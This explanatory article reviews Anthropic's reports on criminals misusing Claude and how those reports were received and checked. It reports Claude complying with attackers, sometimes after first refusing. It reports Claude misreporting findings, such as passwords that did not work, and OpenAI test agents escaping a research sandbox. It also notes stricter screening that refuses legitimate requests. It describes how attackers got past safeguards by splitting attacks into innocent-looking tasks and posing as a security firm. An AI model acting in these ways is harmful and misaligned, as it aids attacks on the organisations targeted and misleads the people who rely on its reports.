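The largest change since the August report is that Anthropic now tries to block more misuse as it happens. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models had safeguards that detect and stop prohibited requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals who need help with work that attackers also do can apply through a verification programme. The team was also developing ways to recognise an agent carrying out many stages of an attack by itself, which would match GTG-2002's activity more closely than searching for malicious code.

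Anthropic released its next model that month in two versions. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with added safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to a less capable model. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes two stages of screening. The first checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse while it processes a request, and the second uses a classifier.

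Stricter screening still blocks some legitimate requests. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed one restriction by letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but kept a wider safety margin overall because the model was better at hacking.

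Anthropic has also begun requiring some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, or of access from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. It can ban accounts that fail. This should make banned accounts harder to replace, but it may be less effective against the North Korean workers, who already have doctored identity documents.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Fable had been on general release for less than three of the nine months covered, and attackers could still use older Claude models, whose safeguards worked inconsistently. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

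## How was the report received, and have its claims held up?

Most commentators accepted Anthropic's account but disagreed about how much it mattered. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called the extortion case "scary" and a significant improvement on what was possible even a few years earlier.

Others were more concerned about speed. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often publish a "proof of concept", a small piece of code that demonstrates the flaw, which criminals then have to turn into a working attack. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, said in ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have 'weaponized' its tools* that AI was already shortening that step. Alina Timofeeva, an adviser on cybercrime and AI, made much the same point in the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*. The August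 report is poor evidence for this claim, though it may well be true. Anthropic did not measure how quickly anyone exploited a newly published flaw, and GTG-2002 seems to have relied at least partly on passwords.

Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, was more skeptical. He thought AI agents could help isolated North Korean workers get hired, but said AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware attacks still began with phishing emails or unpatched software. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told Wired that most groups were not using AI to develop ransomware. Rodrigue Le Bayon, who heads the emergency response team at Orange Cyberdefense, said in The Standard's *Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* that criminals had taken up AI as much as everyone else. This may not contradict Liska, since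 most criminals, like most other people, could be using AI for things other than writing ransomware.

### Mistakes in the coverage

Nivedita Murthy, a consultant at the software security company Black Duck, told ITPro that Claude Code had "a wealth of information" about where to find organisations with weak defences, and had freely given it away. ITPro took this to mean that companies might be putting too much internal data into AI tools.

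According to Anthropic, Claude Code found the weak VPN gateways by scanning for them, as an ordinary scanning program would, and the criminal chose targets from scan results and public information. Nothing in the August report suggests that Claude already knew about the gateways or that the victims had ever given it their data. Murthy's advice to be careful with confidential information is sensible for other reasons, but following it would not have kept GTG-2002 out.

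Anthropic stopped the operation before it was carried out in only one of the ten cases. Infosecurity Magazine erred in the company's favor by reporting that it had stopped many of them in time.

The same article covered PromptLock, which news outlets often reported alongside Anthropic's findings. The Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced it on 26 August as the first known AI-powered ransomware and issued a press release on 27 August, the day Anthropic's report came out. PromptLock contains written instructions for an AI model in place of some of the usual attack code. When it runs, it sends them to a freely available OpenAI model, which writes small programs to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

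PromptLock turned out to be a laboratory prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and colleagues had built it to show that a language model could run a whole ransomware attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin. ESET had said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack. The instructions also included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, which was a clue because a real extortionist would have used an address they could collect from.

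The team's paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), acknowledges that the prototype could not move between machines and lacked advanced ways of avoiding detection. It shows that an attacker might need only a free model, which no company could cut off by banning an account. But it is not evidence that criminals were doing this in 2025, and it does not corroborate the case of GTG-5004, who used Claude to write ransomware in advance. On 3 September, ESET added a note about the academic study and kept the description "first known case of AI-powered ransomware".

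### What can an outsider check?

Outsiders can check very little of the August report. The prompts, instruction file, "profit plan" and ransom notes in it are simulated. In the announcement, Anthropic (2025) captioned a ransom note as an illustration its team made after analysing files from the real operation. The simulated notes presumably resemble the originals, but readers can't tell how closely.

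Most of the genuine exhibits are things that criminals showed to other people, such as the ransomware seller's advertisements and a forum demonstration of how to profile malware victims. Another is a screenshot of someone using the romance-scam bot. Anthropic published no genuine exhibit for GTG-2002, the case that attracted the most attention.

The report also names no victims, so nobody can ask them what happened, and it gives few indicators of compromise. It includes the ransomware seller's website and email address and the name of the romance-scam bot, but no file fingerprints. This omission is strange in the case of the Russian-speaking developer, whose malware was already on VirusTotal, because a fingerprint would have let other researchers find and examine the samples.

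Anthropic could reasonably withhold some of this information. A hospital or church whose records were stolen may not want the publicity, and details of an open investigation could warn the suspect. Anthropic gives neither reason in the August report. Both explain the missing names better than the missing fingerprints, which identify malware rather than its victims.

Careless editing makes the report harder to trust. Most of the synthetic-identity case repeats the stolen-card case, and one sentence appears word for word in two other cases. That sentence describes an actor refining "evasion techniques and operational reliability" with Claude's help, which fits the Russian-speaking malware developer but is an odd description of the criminal who was sorting stolen browsing records.

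Anthropic does not appear to have corrected the synthetic-identity case. In March 2026 its announcement, which has no correction notice, still linked to the same file. Anthropic did correct an error in a different announcement in November 2025, a day after publishing it. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, which recommended the August report to heads of security, listed synthetic identities among the things criminals had done with Claude, although Anthropic had told readers almost nothing about that case except that the service existed.

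Anthropic sells the product whose power the report describes, and a commenter on Schneier's post suspected the company of overstating its agent's part in the crimes. Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic* (2025) that the company's openness was winning it credibility with business customers. But most of the report is about misuse that Anthropic failed to prevent, and heise online was surprised at how bluntly AI companies sometimes describe the effects of their own products.

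Anthropic's admission that criminals misused Claude is fairly good evidence that the misuse happened, because the company would gain little by inventing a crime committed with its own product and would lose a great deal if someone found out. It is much weaker evidence for descriptions such as "unprecedented", which make Claude sound impressive as well as dangerous.

### The backlash of November 2025

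The harshest criticism came in November 2025 and concerned a different report. Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The operators built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude, so each task looked innocent by itself. They also told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company test defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness and exploiting it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators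 had to check its results.

Klein told CyberScoop in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had done the hardest part, which was building the framework. Klein thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the tools or server addresses the attackers used. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that defenders minded because an organisation that finds these details in its own records can infer that the same attackers have been there, and has no way to tell without them. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and pointed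 out that the security firm Volexity had included indicators in its own October report on a suspected Chinese group using AI.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often humans had to step in. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with companies and research labs under information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly.

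Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. In *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, Jones (2025) argued more mildly that such disclosures show off the product and make Anthropic look like the responsible company in its industry.

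The complaint about indicators also applies to the August report, although it attracted far less attention there. The doubts about Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work do not apply, because Anthropic gave no such figure for GTG-2002.

### Did such attacks become common?

Anthropic predicted in August 2025 that attacks like GTG-2002's would become "increasingly common". It published its next large collection of cases on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic found that AI had carried out or orchestrated most of the cyber operations it described.

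The closest successors to GTG-2002 were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large-scale data extortion. Anthropic compared their use of AI to vibe hacking. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another attack, intruders used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Affiliates also stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom.

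A separate Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million from the victim or by selling the data. They later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days.

One of the August report's more exaggerated claims has since come true. Anthropic had warned of attacks that adapt to defences in real time, based on a criminal who asked Claude for a new way to disguise malware when the old one failed. By 2026 a Russian espionage group was using AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, an attack on hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, in July 2026, which gives this case some outside support.

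White's scepticism has also held up. The attacks in the September report relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and Anthropic wrote that none depended on an entirely new technique. People still decided how to make money from the victims, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

Anthropic gave outsiders more to check this time. It published indicators for several cases, including the addresses attackers had connected from. For a French-speaking hacktivist, it separated the 42 organisations targeted from the 14 or more whose systems the hacktivist got into. It had not made that distinction for GTG-2002's 17 organisations. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* blurred the distinction by saying the Russian group "hit" more than 20 organisations, when Anthropic's count included some that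 appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. Anthropic still had a commercial interest in how it came across because, as WDBO noted, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn.

The security company Sophos monitors customers' computers and responds to attacks on them, and its records look very different. Its *Fake AI, real malware* reviews cases from July 2025 to June 2026, 86 of which staff had tagged as involving AI. Of those, 34 were genuine malicious activity, 25 were harmless AI programming tools that had set off alarms, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Sophos' researchers added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38 malicious cases.

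In 35 of the 38, the attackers were exploiting the popularity of AI products. Most had made fake versions of AI software that infected anyone who installed them, and 26 used Claude's name as bait. Only three cases involved attackers using AI as a tool:

- Someone used the coding agent Cursor to develop and test ways of avoiding detection.
- A ransomware attacker used code that AI may have written. The ransomware was so crude that it encrypted its own ransom note.
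- An attacker built a program for controlling victims' computers with Claude's help.

A person was in charge each time, and Sophos confirmed no case in which an AI agent ran the attack. Sophos expects criminals to catch up with what the models can do. It points to OpenAI test agents that escaped a research sandbox and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

None of the 34 confirmed cases from the original tagging involved attackers using AI. The three that did were all among the four cases the researchers added. This probably reflects what defenders can see more than what criminals do. Defenders usually see only the commands that reach a victim's machine, and those look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Sophos could trace the remote-control program to Claude because its developer had left the project on a public website, with an account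 called "claude" listed as a contributor.

So neither source shows how common AI-run attacks are. Anthropic can watch an attacker at work only if the attacker uses Claude and Anthropic notices. AI ran the attack in most of its cases, but Anthropic chose those cases for being "the most notable and novel". Sophos sees only its own customers, and the 38 can't be turned into a rate because Sophos doesn't give the total number of cases it handled that year. Neither source gives a comparable count for the previous year.

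The prediction was probably right about the direction of change. Anthropic reported one extortion case of this kind in August 2025 and several a year later, though better detection could account for part of the increase. It is much less clear how far the change has spread. In the cases Sophos could identify, its customers encountered fake copies of Claude far more often than attacks run by the real one.
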